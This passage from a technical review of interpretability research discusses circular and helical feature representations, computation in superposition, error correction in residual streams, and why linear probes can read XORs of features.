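| Friday | −0.90 | −0.43 |
| Saturday | −0.22 | −0.97 |
| Sunday | 0.62 | −0.78 |

We can describe these points with seven atoms, one for each day, with exactly one active at a time. Or we can use two atoms, along the x and y axes, which are both active on every day except Monday. Both descriptions reconstruct all seven days perfectly.

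Adding times between the days doesn't settle whether the features are single directions or a circle. The point halfway from Monday to Tuesday is 0.555 times the Monday atom plus 0.555 times the Tuesday atom. Any point in the plane is a combination of two neighbouring day atoms, so the seven-atom dictionary reconstructs every point exactly with at most two atoms active.

The usual sparsity penalty is lower for the seven atoms, at 1 per day, than for the two axes, which average 1.27. But the penalty was also lower for a single "red square" atom than for separate colour and shape atoms, so a lower penalty isn't evidence about what the network uses.

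Arithmetic could be such evidence. Suppose a network works out "two days after Saturday" by turning the circle through two sevenths of a full turn, an angle φ of about 103 degrees. The new coordinates are

$$x' = x\cos\varphi - y\sin\varphi, \qquad y' = x\sin\varphi + y\cos\varphi$$

For Saturday, $x'$ is 0.05 + 0.95 = 1 and $y'$ is −0.22 + 0.22 = 0, which is Monday. The week wraps around without a special rule, and the same four multiplications work for all 49 combinations of a day and a number of days from one to seven. Each new coordinate depends on both old ones, so the network would be using the pair as a unit. A network that treated the days as seven unrelated items would need something like a table with 49 entries. We could tell the two networks apart by their neurons, which would respond smoothly to angles in the first and to particular combinations of day and number in the second.

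### Replacing one day with another

Engels and colleagues gave models prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Llama 3 8B got 29 of 49 weekday questions and 143 of 144 month questions right, and Mistral 7B got 31 and 125. GPT-2 also has the circles but got only 8 and 10 right, about what guessing would give, so a model can have a circle without being able to do arithmetic with it.

To test whether the two larger models use their circles, the researchers trained a linear probe to find the circle within the five directions along which the activations vary most. At the token for the day, they replaced one day's coordinates on the circle with another's and set the rest of the activation to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation, and usually more than replacing all five directions.

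The circle from the SAE search also worked. At layer 8 of Mistral, using it put the new answer 2.01 points ahead of the old one on the model's internal scores, compared with 2.58 for a probe trained for the task. At layer 6, the SAE's circle gave a lead of 2.32, while the layer-8 probe gave none. When the researchers moved the activation to other places inside and outside the circle, the pattern of answers suggested that Mistral uses the angle to determine the day.

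These experiments show that the models read the day from the circle. Engels and colleagues went further and called the circles the fundamental unit of computation in these tasks. But a model that looked up the answer in a table with 49 entries would also need to identify the day, so it would respond to the same interventions.

### Numbers on a helix

Work on ordinary addition suggested how a language model might calculate with circles. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B as they added numbers from 0 to 99. They modelled the activation for a number $a$ as a sum of nine fixed vectors, multiplied by

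$$a \quad\text{and}\quad \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T} \quad\text{for } T = 2, 5, 10, 100$$

A line combined with one circle is a helix, or corkscrew, and a line combined with four circles is called a generalised helix. The circle with $T = 10$, for example, represents the last digit.

Representing numbers along a single line leaves little room for error, though it seems simpler than using a circle. If 100 numbers are spaced evenly along a line of length 2, neighbours are only 0.02 apart, whereas ten positions spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1 are 0.62 from their neighbours. Kantamneni and Tegmark conjecture that models use circles for accuracy.

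Replacing GPT-J's activation for a number with the one the helix predicted raised the score of the correct sum by 7.21. The true activation raised it by 8.34, its nine largest principal components by 6.13, and a polynomial with the same number of terms by 3.09. But the principal components did better than the helix on three of five other tasks, including multiplication by 1.5, so the model probably stores more about a number than the helix captures.

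They propose that the models add by turning these circles, a method that earlier researchers had called the "Clock" algorithm in small transformers trained on modular addition. In GPT-J, attention heads copy the two numbers to the last token, the MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and later layers read the answer from it. The trigonometric identity

$$\cos(a+b) = \cos a\cos b - \sin a\sin b$$

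would do the middle step, but they couldn't isolate that calculation in the network. The helix for the sum also had less effect in Llama than in the other two models.

### Six months after August

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B doesn't do the same with the weekday circle, though that was the obvious guess for language models. To add six months to August, it turns August into 8, adds six to get 14, and then converts 14 into February.

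They first located the calculation in the layer 18 MLP. Just before this MLP, they could change the starting day or month at the last token with over 95% accuracy. Just after it, this became much harder, but they could change the answer instead. They couldn't reliably find a circle for the answer at that token until layers 22 to 25, which is too late for the calculation to depend on that circle.

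They then moved parts of activations between prompts. After a transplant from "6+8=", a question about months tended to produce "February". A transplant from "six months after August" into a sum tended to produce 14. Transplants from months into sums gave the predicted number in over 60% of cases, counting answers exactly 100 too high as correct, and never gave a month. Month questions with the same answer, March, produced different numbers, such as 3 and 15. On a month circle, 3 and 15 would be the same point, so the model was still working with ordinary numbers.

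About 0.2% of the neurons in the layer's MLP, 28 in total, perform most of this computation. Switching them off reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the others in the layer reduced it only to 86%. The neurons form groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Within a group, the outputs add up to a vector whose angle gives the remainder when the sum is divided by that period.

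So the model does calculate with circles, but the circles represent numbers. Even there, the calculation isn't purely rotation. One neuron has an input that responds when the starting hour is a multiple of five and another that responds when the number of hours to add leaves a remainder of one on division by five, which looks more like an entry in a table. The period-2 "circle" is an ordinary one-dimensional feature for whether a sum is even or odd, because $\sin(\pi n)$ is zero for every whole number $n$.

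Part of the mechanism is still unexplained. Feucht and colleagues could change the answer through the number circles only by scaling them to ten times their normal size, so other parts of the activation probably contribute. They also didn't study how the model gets from 14 to February, and they tested only one model.

The weekday circle is therefore weaker evidence against one-dimensional features than it first seemed. Seven atoms might be enough for Llama both to recognise the day and to output the answer later.

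### Counting characters

A better example of a rotation comes from Claude 3.5 Haiku. To predict where each line will end in text with a fixed line width, a model has to track how many characters the current line contains. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studies how Haiku does this.

The researchers averaged the model's activations for each character count from 1 to 150. The averages formed a twisting curve, and the researchers needed six dimensions to capture 95% of its variance. A linear probe could still predict the count with an $R^2$ of 0.985. This shows only that the count increases fairly steadily along some direction, not that the model stores it along a single direction, because the curve may bend in others.

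Their dictionary contained ten latents for the character count, each active over a range such as 35 to 55 characters. Usually two were active at once, and together the ten reconstructed the curve closely, with slight kinks. The weekday circle can also be described either as separate directions or as a single shape, but for the character count the researchers found a mechanism that acts on the whole curve.

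To estimate how much of the line is left, the model has to compare the current count with the line width, which lies on a second curve. An attention head compares two activations by multiplying one by a matrix and taking a dot product with the other. In some heads, this matrix rotates one curve so it lines up with the other at a fixed offset. The dot product is then large when the count is a certain distance below the line width, whatever the width is. Combining several heads with different offsets makes this estimate precise.

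Gurnee and colleagues describe the atoms and the curve as two valid views of the same computation, and found the atoms useful for discovering it. But the atoms break one rotation into many small interactions, which they call a "complexity tax". This example weakens the strong hypothesis more by showing that its description can be needlessly long than by refuting it.

### Steering along a curve

The two descriptions also lead to different ways of steering. If each day is a separate atom, the natural way to change Monday into Thursday is to turn the Monday atom down and the Thursday atom up. On our circle, this moves the activation along a straight line through (0.05, 0.22), where it has less than a quarter of its normal length. The alternative is to move the activation around the circle, through Tuesday and Wednesday.

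Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, compared these methods in Llama 3.1 8B. When they followed the curve, probability moved smoothly from each day to the next. When they went straight, it jumped between days that aren't adjacent, and sometimes unrelated words became more likely than any day. They measured how far the model's predictions strayed from those it makes without steering:

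| Concept | Along the curve | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

This is good evidence that the space between days affects the output. But the steering was at layer 28 of 32, long after the addition in layer 18, so it reveals little about how the model computes the answer. The link between the curve and the output is also less surprising that late, when the model has little left to do except produce the next word.

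Curves like these appear in more than one model. Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, compared candidate shapes for dates, times of day, durations and other time concepts in three model families. For each shape, they looked for a linear projection in which the distances between activations matched those expected for that shape, then checked the fit on new examples. Calendar dates fitted a circle, and other concepts fitted lines or separate clusters. Adding noise to the projected dimensions made the models' answers worse, while the same amount of noise in random dimensions had little effect. But the scores for different shapes were often close, so the evidence for a circle may be only slightly stronger than the evidence for a semicircle.

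### Olah's revised definition

Lee and colleagues list circles and spirals as counterexamples to the strong hypothesis. Whether they are depends on what "linear" means. Early versions of Engels and colleagues' paper started a debate about this, and in July 2024 Olah dropped one-dimensionality from the definition and kept two conditions:

- Features combine by addition.
- Making a feature more intense scales its vector and leaves its meaning unchanged.

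A circle can meet both conditions. Each point on it defines a ray from the origin. Moving outwards along the Tuesday ray means "more strongly Tuesday", while changing the day means changing the angle. Each ray is like an ordinary one-dimensional feature, which explains why probes and steering vectors work on circles. But there are infinitely many rays and no natural way to pick seven. The GPT-2 results fit this well, because the weekday points form a cone, and distance along its axis apparently measures intensity. Engels and colleagues accept that their circles are linear in Olah's sense.

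The character-count curve fits the definition too, and Gurnee and colleagues describe it in these terms. The helix probably fits as well, since different numbers lie on different rays. But Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced activations with points on the helix itself, which doesn't test whether doubling the vector for 10 gives a stronger 10 or something closer to 20.

### Position stored as magnitude

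One known representation doesn't fit even Olah's definition. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024), Csordás, Manning and colleagues trained small recurrent networks to memorise up to nine tokens, drawn from a set of 30, and repeat them in order. These networks read one token at a time and update a single activation.

The smallest networks stored a token along roughly the same direction wherever it appeared, and used the size of the vector to record its position. For example, let token A be (1, 0) and token B be (0, 1), and multiply the first, second and third tokens by 1, 0.1 and 0.01. The sequence ABA is then

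$$1\cdot(1,0) + 0.1\cdot(0,1) + 0.01\cdot(1,0) = (1.01,\ 0.10)$$

The largest part gives the first token. Once the network has output that token, it can subtract that part, which leaves the second token's part as the largest. Csordás and colleagues call these "onion" representations because the network peels off one layer at a time.

No linear probe can read the second token directly. The second token is A when the first coordinate is 0.10, 0.11, 1.10 or 1.11, and B when it is 0.00, 0.01, 1.00 or 1.01. The two coordinates always add up to 1.11, so a linear probe can only compare the first one with a threshold, and no threshold separates the A values from the B values.

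To find out which code the networks used, the researchers tried to change stored tokens on three different assumptions:

| Size of activation | Each position has its own subspace | Each pair of neighbouring tokens has its own subspace | Onion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 256 | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

Only the onion method worked in the smallest networks. It also worked in the largest, which have a separate subspace for each position, so its success alone doesn't show that a network uses an onion code. The stronger evidence is that the other two methods failed in the smallest networks, and that neither linear nor nonlinear probes could decode the whole sequence at once from the 64-dimensional networks. A probe that decoded the tokens in order, removing each one before decoding the next, was almost perfect.

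Even an onion representation is a sum of vectors. To change a token, the researchers added a vector that depended only on the old token, the new one and the position. But the representation fails Olah's second condition, that scaling up a feature's vector makes the same feature more intense. Multiplying the vector for "A in second place" by ten gives "A in first place" instead.

These were toy networks of a kind that transformers have largely replaced, and the code is only useful for reading a sequence in order. Csordás and colleagues didn't test any large language models, but they suspect that such models might also benefit from the code, because these models fit many features into relatively few dimensions.

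### Damage to the five claims

These examples affect the strong hypothesis's five claims differently.

| Example | Claims damaged | How serious the damage is |
|---|---|---|
| Weekday and month circles | One-dimensionality | Moderate. The model reads the day from the circle and uses the space between days, but Llama doesn't do its calendar arithmetic there. |
| Number helix | One-dimensionality, and sparsity within the feature | Fairly serious. A number needs up to nine values at once, and models use several of the circles to add. |
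| Character-count curve | One-dimensionality, and mechanism in part | Fairly serious. Ten atoms can describe the computation, but a rotation describes it more simply. |
| Onion code | One-dimensionality and mechanism | Severe, but only in small recurrent networks. One direction carries several features, and the network separates them by size. |

None of the examples contradicts the claim that features combine by addition. Someone who gives up the claim that every feature is one-dimensional, as Olah did, can keep most of the strong hypothesis by replacing some of the single directions with small subspaces, as Engels and colleagues propose.

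How much circular and curved features matter in practice depends on how common they are. Most of the clear examples involve dates, numbers or positions, which have an obvious order. Engels and colleagues found few others that they could interpret, and didn't know whether such features are rare, whether they usually have more than two dimensions, or whether the search missed them. If they are rare, Smith's looser wording of the strong hypothesis could still hold.

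## Can a network compute on features while they share neurons?

Even if every feature has a single direction, the step from one layer to the next is nonlinear. Under the strong hypothesis, we can still describe this step in terms of features, because the feature values at one layer determine those at the next, up to small errors. This is easy to check if each new feature has its own neuron. But if thousands of features share the same neurons, each neuron responds to many of them, and the errors could build up from layer to layer until the description is no longer accurate.

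### Two grades of linear representation

Whether the description holds depends on how accurately the next layer can read each feature. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, distinguish two grades of linear representation for features that are either present (1) or absent (0). A feature is linearly separable if some direction $r$ gives a higher reading for every activation with the feature than for any activation without it. A feature is ε-linearly represented if the reading is always within ε of the correct value, which Garg and colleagues call linear accessibility.

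Linear separability allows the gap between "present" and "absent" to be arbitrarily small. Suppose the activations fill a square, with coordinates $x$ and $y$ between −1 and 1. Feature A is present when $x$ is positive and feature B when $y$ is positive, so both are linearly separable. To compute "A and B", the next layer has to output 1 at the point (0.001, 1) and 0 at (−0.001, 1). An MLP with fixed weights can magnify a small difference only by a limited factor, so when two such points are close enough, no readout can be near 1 for one and near 0 for the other.

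Hänni and colleagues argue that no MLP layer could make "A and B" even linearly separable in this example, but three ReLUs are enough for that:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(y) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-y) - \mathrm{ReLU}(y-x) = \min(x, y)$$

The smaller coordinate is positive exactly when both features are present. But it can be arbitrarily close to zero, so a little interference from other features would change the answer.

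ε-linearly represented features don't have this problem. One neuron can add the two readings and subtract 1:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(r_A\cdot h + r_B\cdot h - 1)$$

The two readings together are within 2ε of 0, 1 or 2, so $z$ is within 2ε of the right answer. Two more neurons can then remove the error, because

$$3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z - \tfrac13) - 3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z-\tfrac23)$$

is exactly 0 when $z$ is below 1/3 and exactly 1 when it is above 2/3. If ε is less than 1/6, the result is perfect, and the next layer can use it in the same way.

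A probe that classifies every test example correctly shows only that a feature is linearly separable on those examples. The claim about mechanism requires more than separability, so researchers who want to support it should also report how far the probe's readings are from the correct values.

### Every pair of features at once

The circuit above needs at least one neuron for every pair of features. With $m$ features there are $m(m-1)/2$ pairs, or 499,500 for 1,000 features. Hänni and colleagues show that a layer can compute the AND of every pair with far fewer neurons, as long as few features are active at once. They call this task the universal AND.

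The construction has three steps:

1. For each neuron, choose a random subset of the features, including each feature with probability $p$. Give those features a weight of 1 and the others a weight of 0.
2. Give every neuron a bias of −1, followed by a ReLU. A neuron then outputs zero unless at least two features in its subset are active.
3. To read the AND of features $i$ and $j$, average the outputs of all the neurons whose subsets contain both.

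For example, take 1,000 features, 10,000 neurons and $p = 0.05$. Each neuron's subset contains about 50 features, and each pair of features shares about 25 neurons. If both members of a pair are active, all 25 neurons output at least 1. If only one is active, a neuron outputs zero unless its subset happens to contain another active feature. With five active features, the average readings are:

| Active members of the pair | Correct answer | Average reading |
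|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 1.15 |
| One | 0 | 0.20 |
| Neither | 0 | 0.02 |

The errors come from the other active features. When one member of the pair is active, each of the four others is in a given neuron's subset with probability 0.05, which gives the average error of 0.20. When neither is active, a neuron's output is nonzero only if its subset contains two of the others, which is much rarer. These errors only raise the output, so a threshold of 0.9 would classify nearly every pair correctly, using a fiftieth of the neurons the simple circuit needs.

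A smaller $p$ reduces interference, but if $p$ is too small, some pairs of features share no neurons. Hänni and colleagues set $p$ to $\log^2 m/\sqrt d$, where $d$ is now the number of neurons. For a fixed number of active features $s$, the error is then at most proportional to $s^2\log^2 m/\sqrt d$ when at least one member of the pair is active, and to $s^3\log^4 m/d$ when neither is. Both bounds shrink to zero as the layer gets wider.

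Sharing neurons is therefore compatible with the strong hypothesis. No single neuron in this layer has a clear meaning, but "this output is the AND of those two inputs" describes the computation correctly. A neuron-by-neuron description would be a list of 10,000 random subsets.

### Bounds for very large networks

Their Theorem 1 states that this layer computes every pairwise AND to within ε if its width is

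$$d = \tilde O(1/\varepsilon^2)$$

where the tilde means that the formula leaves out powers of $\log m$. This theorem assumes that each input feature has its own coordinate. In Theorem 2, the inputs are in superposition too, and the width rises to

$$d = \tilde O(\sqrt m/\varepsilon^2)$$

The layer now has to extract each feature from overlapping directions before combining it with others. Every neuron takes input from a fixed fraction of the features, so it picks up a little interference from each one.

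The paper's abstract gives $\tilde O(m^{2/3})$ for the same task, the same exponent as Theorem 8, which is about deep networks. For a million features, the two exponents give 1,000 and 10,000 neurons, but neither is a usable estimate because both leave out logarithmic factors.

In Theorem 1, the missing factor is about $\log^8 m$. Shi and colleagues calculate that this is about 2.5 × 10¹⁰ for a million features, using logarithms to base 2. The simple circuit, with one neuron per pair, needs 5 × 10¹¹ neurons. For an error of 0.1, the bound is 2.5 × 10¹² neurons, five times as many. The example with 1,000 features shows that the construction can work well at moderate sizes, but we can't work out how well from the theorem. An earlier post, *Toward A Mathematical Framework for Computation in Superposition*, predicted that real models using something similar would differ from it in important ways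 to keep errors low at a finite width.

### ANDs in a random network

The universal AND works even when the weights are random. In Theorem 3, Hänni and colleagues draw them all from a normal distribution and set the biases to zero. To read the AND of two features, they add up the activations of the neurons where the two features' weights have the same sign, subtract the activations of those where the signs differ, and rescale the result.

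If only one of the two features is active, the other feature's weights have no effect on the neurons. The signs of those weights are then unrelated to the neurons' outputs, so the additions and subtractions cancel on average. If both features are active, weights with the same sign reinforce each other and weights with opposite signs partly cancel. Neurons whose two weights have the same sign therefore receive larger inputs, both positive and negative. The ReLU turns the negative inputs into zeros, so these neurons have a higher average output than the others, and the total is positive.

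With enough neurons, we can read any pairwise AND of features from an untrained layer. Hänni and colleagues suggest that this may explain why probes can read XORs of unrelated features.

### Many layers in a row

Each layer passes its errors to the next, and over many layers they could grow exponentially. To prevent this, Hänni and colleagues alternate computing layers with layers that only correct errors. A correcting layer reads each feature, writes it to a new random set of neurons as 1s and −1s, and rounds each neuron's value to the nearest whole number between −2 and 2. The rounding function is a staircase built from the same pairs of ReLUs as above. Rounding works if the interference on each neuron is less than 1/3 and three or more active features rarely share a neuron.

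With these layers, a network of width $d$ can imitate a circuit with about $d^{1.5}$ features per layer, again ignoring logarithmic factors, for nearly all allowed inputs. The circuit can be very deep, and the network needs two layers for each circuit layer. Shi and colleagues point out that the proof is a sketch with draft supporting material.

The features also have to remain sparse at every layer. If five features are active, ten pairs are active, and those make 45 pairs of pairs, so a deep network can compute only the ANDs that matter. Hänni and colleagues considered it an open question whether a large share of real features are sparse at all. Their theorems cover only features that are present or absent, which excludes quantities such as the character count represented in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

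### Computing features takes more room than storing them

Selecting which features to compute has a cost of its own. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, consider an architecture that can compute any ordered list of $m'$ ANDs, depending on how we set its weights. We can arrange $m'$ ANDs in $m'!$ different orders, and each order needs different weights. The weights must therefore hold at least $\log_2(m'!)$ bits, which is roughly $m'\log_2 m'$. If a network has a fixed number of layers, each with $n^2$ weights of fixed precision, it follows that

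$$n \ge c\,\sqrt{m'\log m'}$$

for some constant $c$. The bound still holds, with a different constant, if the network may make some mistakes. Storing the same features takes only about $\log m'$ dimensions. The table compares the earlier formula for storing features, with five active and an error of 0.5, with the minimum for computing them in a single layer of 8-bit weights.

| Features | Dimensions that suffice for storage | Neurons needed for computation |
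|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 5,500 | 1,500 |
| 1 trillion | 11,000 | 2.2 million |

At a million features, storage is still the tighter constraint, at least with this strict guarantee, but at a trillion the limit on computation is much tighter. In general, $n$ neurons can compute at most about $n^2/\log n$ features.

The universal AND computes about $m^2/2$ features with roughly $\sqrt m$ neurons without breaking this limit. As Shi and colleagues explain, it always computes the same list, so its weights don't have to specify which ANDs we want. Facts about the world are more like an arbitrary list, because we can't work out the name of a capital from the name of its country.

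This limit allows very large numbers of features. Olah's estimate implied that Claude has more than a billion. If each were an arbitrary AND of two others, a billion features would take about 28 billion bits, or 3.6 billion 8-bit weights, which would fit in a large model.

Adler and Shavit also give a construction that nearly reaches the limit, using about $\sqrt{m'}\log m'$ neurons. It makes no errors, so it can be repeated over any number of layers without a separate correction step. However, it assumes that only a small, fixed number of features are active. Allowing $v$ active features multiplies the number of neurons by about $v2^v\log m$, and $v2^v$ is 10,240 when $v$ is 10.

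### Exact thresholds for pairs

These results give growth rates without the constants. *Two Geometries of Computation in Superposition* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, October 2026) supplies the constants for a simpler setting, in which $m$ features are stored along random directions and a random $k$ of them are active. Each pair of features has its own output unit, which adds the two features' readings and signals that both are active if the total exceeds a threshold. The natural threshold is 1.5, halfway between the ideal totals for one active feature and two. The paper's results concern the dimensions of the shared activation, so they don't limit the number of output units.

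They obtain four answers, depending on the threshold and on what counts as success. The third column below applies when $k$ is extremely small compared with $m$. The last column gives the results of their full formulas for 300 active features out of 34 million, roughly the figures for Claude 3 Sonnet's largest dictionary.

| Requirement | Threshold | Dimensions, very sparse case | 300 of 34 million |
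|---|---|---|---|
| Expected number of errors close to zero | 1.5 | $16\,k\ln m$ | 111,000 |
| No errors on almost any input | 1.5 | $8\,k\ln m$ | 103,000 |
| Expected number of errors close to zero | Best | $4\,k\ln m$ | 80,000 |
| No errors on almost any input | Best | $2\,k\ln m$ | 77,000 |

The two requirements differ because the pairs share readings. If one active feature's reading is unusually high, its pairs with many inactive features can all be wrong at once. Such inputs are rare but produce so many errors that they dominate the average. In one test, Li and colleagues drew 4,096 random cases and found no errors, although the expected number per case was about 2.8 × 10¹⁹. Raising the threshold helps because pairs with one active member greatly outnumber pairs with two.

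By the same formulas, reading the 34 million features one at a time would take about 26,000 dimensions, roughly a third of what computing on them takes. Both figures are far below the 25 million that the earlier worst-case guarantee required. Li and colleagues also find that the width has to grow as $k^2\log m$ for the worst possible inputs. A large model's residual stream has tens of thousands of dimensions, so the strong hypothesis's account of computation is at least roughly feasible if errors on a few unlucky inputs are acceptable.

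### Fifty neurons and a hundred features

A construction shows that suitable weights exist, but training may never produce them. Researchers have tested this on a very small network, and their interpretation of it has changed twice.

Braun and colleagues introduced the network in 2025 as a test case for parameter decomposition. It has 100 input features, which are usually zero and otherwise lie between −1 and 1, and it has to apply a ReLU to each of them with only 50 neurons. One obvious solution is to give 50 features a neuron each and ignore the rest. An ignored feature has an average squared error of 1/6 when it is active, so the average over all 100 features is 1/12, or 0.0833. The trained network had a lower error, and Braun and colleagues concluded that it was computing more functions than it had neurons.

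Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, found another explanation. The original network places its 100 features along random directions in a 1,000-dimensional residual stream and later reads them back along the same directions. Those directions overlap slightly, so a little of each input leaks into the other outputs. Bhagat and colleagues show that training this network is the same as training a plain MLP on the target

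$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + Mx$$

where the matrix $M$ mixes the inputs. Part of the task was therefore to reproduce this mixture, which has nothing to do with computing 100 ReLUs.

When they set $M$ to zero, the advantage disappeared. A network trained with the mixture also fell straight back to the level of the obvious solution when they kept training it without the mixture. A larger $M$ increased the advantage up to a point, and the neurons mostly used the 50 directions that matter most in $M$. Bhagat and colleagues first presented this work at a workshop in December 2025 and posted it in June 2026. They couldn't fully explain how the network uses the mixture, and Shi and colleagues note that the curves come from single training runs.

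In *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (July 2026), Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim removed the mixture and changed the loss. With the usual squared error, the network still learned only half of the 100 features. With the fourth power of the error, it learned all of them about equally well. Heimersheim also worked on both earlier papers.

The exponent applied to the errors affects whether a network shares neurons between features. Suppose it can either get one feature right and miss another by 1, or miss both by 0.8. The squared errors add up to 1 in the first case and 1.28 in the second, so minimising squared error favours ignoring a feature. The fourth powers add up to 1 and 0.82, so minimising them favours sharing. In the experiments, every exponent tested above 2, from 2.5 to 8, led to sharing.

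The researchers could also explain most of how the new network works. Each feature activates its own set of 5 to 7 neurons, and each neuron is shared by 10 to 12 features. The output weights identify a feature from its set. When the researchers moved one feature's pattern of activity onto another feature's neurons, the second feature became the strongest output in every pair they tested. A simplified network with the same sets and only three adjustable numbers had a loss 1.13 times that of the trained network, compared with 28 times for the obvious solution.

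This is good evidence that training can find shared computation, and the random-looking sets resemble those in the universal AND. But the outputs are only about 81% of what they should be, which limits how much an active feature leaks into the others. The network also has a single layer, so no later layer has to compute with its outputs.

Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, found the same dependence on the loss when they trained 400 small networks. They measured the least interference that any linear readout of a network's features could achieve and compared it with the theoretical minimum for that many features and dimensions. Networks trained with squared error had at least 18 times the theoretical minimum, while those trained with the fourth-power loss almost exactly matched it. Random directions also come that close, so reaching the minimum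 doesn't show that a network has learned an efficient arrangement.

Squared error doesn't always prevent shared computation. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment in which Elhage and colleagues trained a network to output the absolute values of more features than it had neurons. When one feature wrongly increased another's output, a second neuron learned to push that output below zero, and the final ReLU set it to zero. In another experiment, Adler and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer networks on ANDs and found signs of the routing that Adler and Shavit had used in their construction. The learned solution seems to depend on the task as well as the loss. Language models are trained to predict the next token, which resembles none of these tasks, so we can't infer from these toy results which kind of solution language models contain.

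### Error correction in language models

If a language model computes in superposition over many layers, it needs some way to remove interference. Small disturbances to an activation should then have little effect on the output. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) tested this by gradually moving an activation from its value on one prompt to its value on another. The output hardly changed at first, then changed sharply over a short distance. These stable regions were absent in untrained models, and their boundaries became sharper with more training and in larger models.

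This fits error correction, but superposition isn't the only possible cause. A network with one neuron per feature could also be insensitive to small changes, because its output depends on which features are present. Computation in superposition predicts more specifically that a model should respond more to a push along a real feature than to an equally large push along a mixture of features, because the mixture looks more like interference.

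Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested this prediction in six models with between 1.7 and 9 billion parameters. They rotated an early activation towards a chosen direction and recorded how far they could turn it before a late layer's activation changed by a set amount. They did this for pairs of directions, such as wealth and gender, and for mixtures of the two. They modelled the effect of a push with components $v_1$ and $v_2$ along the two directions as depending on

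$$w_1|v_1|^p + w_2|v_2|^p$$

where the weights allow for one direction being more sensitive than the other. If $p$ is 2, the model treats the two directions no differently from other directions in the same plane, apart from the overall difference in sensitivity. A quadratic rule of this kind also can't single out more directions than the space has dimensions, which superposition requires. If $p$ is above 2, a mixture needs a larger push than a pure feature.

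For directions built from contrasting prompts, $p$ was about 2.3. It was closer to 2, but still above it, for SAE atoms and for directions chosen for their large effect on later layers. It was about 2 for random directions and principal components. The effect has the predicted sign and appears in all six models, but it is small. With $p = 2.3$ and two equally sensitive directions, an even mixture of the two needs a push only about 5% larger than a pure feature does. The researchers acknowledge that they can't settle the question without knowing the models' true features.

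Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, compared whole activations in Llama, OLMo and Qwen models with artificial ones that had the same averages and correlations. Real activations usually grew slightly longer from layer to layer, while artificial ones often shrank at first and then gradually began to behave like real ones, as if the model were correcting them. Pairs of real activations, unlike pairs of artificial ones, usually had a barrier between them, a region where a small change in the input caused a large change in the output. Citing earlier work and their own observations, the researchers attribute the correction mainly to the MLPs, where the theory also places it.

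In one case, the regions matched a single feature. Activations from refusals and from compliant answers in Llama 3 8B Instruct fell into two separate regions along the refusal direction, and moving one token's activation into the refusal region was enough to make the model refuse a harmless request. This resembles a feature that later layers round to "present" or "absent". But most of the evidence is about entire activations. A model could pull these back towards familiar examples without correcting each feature separately, while the strong hypothesis requires each feature to stay accurate.

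## What it means that probes can read XORs of unrelated features

In January 2024 the interpretability researcher Sam Marks found that linear probes could read XORs of unrelated features from a language model almost perfectly. The XOR of two features, written a ⊕ b, is true when exactly one of them is true. Hänni and colleagues proved that a layer with random weights makes every pairwise AND readable, which helps to explain Marks's finding. If probes can read combinations that have no apparent use in the model, a good probe score is weaker evidence that something is a feature.

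### Why two directions aren't enough

Suppose a network stores features a and b along two perpendicular axes, with 1 for present and 0 for absent. Every activation is then one of four points, and XOR is true at (1, 0) and (0, 1). Any linear readout $r$, with or without a constant, satisfies

$$r(0,0) + r(1,1) = r(1,0) + r(0,1)$$

To detect XOR, $r$ would have to be above some threshold at both points on the right and below it at both points on the left. The two sums would then differ, so no such readout exists. Disc colour in OthelloGPT is also an XOR, because a disc is white when exactly one of "mine" and "Black to move" is true.

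Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, confirmed this on artificial data. They placed two binary features along random directions in 64 dimensions and tested whether probes could detect when the features were equal, which is XOR with the labels swapped. A linear probe was right 50.1% of the time, while a probe that could multiply coordinates was right every time.

A third direction solves the problem if it carries the AND of the two features:

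$$a \oplus b = a + b - 2\,(a \wedge b)$$

| a | b | a AND b | a + b − 2(a AND b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A linear probe can read XOR here only if AND has its own direction. With only the directions for a and b, a probe can detect AND by checking whether a + b exceeds 1.5, and OR by checking whether it exceeds 0.5. But both checks use the same direction with different thresholds, so a linear probe can't combine them to get XOR. A single neuron that computes ReLU(a + b − 1) adds the direction for AND.

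Every function of two binary features has the form $c_0 + c_1a + c_2b + c_3ab$, so a direction for any function with a nonzero $c_3$, not just AND, makes all sixteen such functions readable.

The third direction can also be very faint. If the activation is (a, b, 0.01ab), adding the first two coordinates and subtracting 200 times the third gives XOR exactly. But an error of only 0.0025 in the third coordinate would move the result by 0.5, which is enough to reach the threshold. So XOR can be linearly separable in a network that doesn't represent it robustly enough for later layers to use.

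### Alice, Bob and the word "not"

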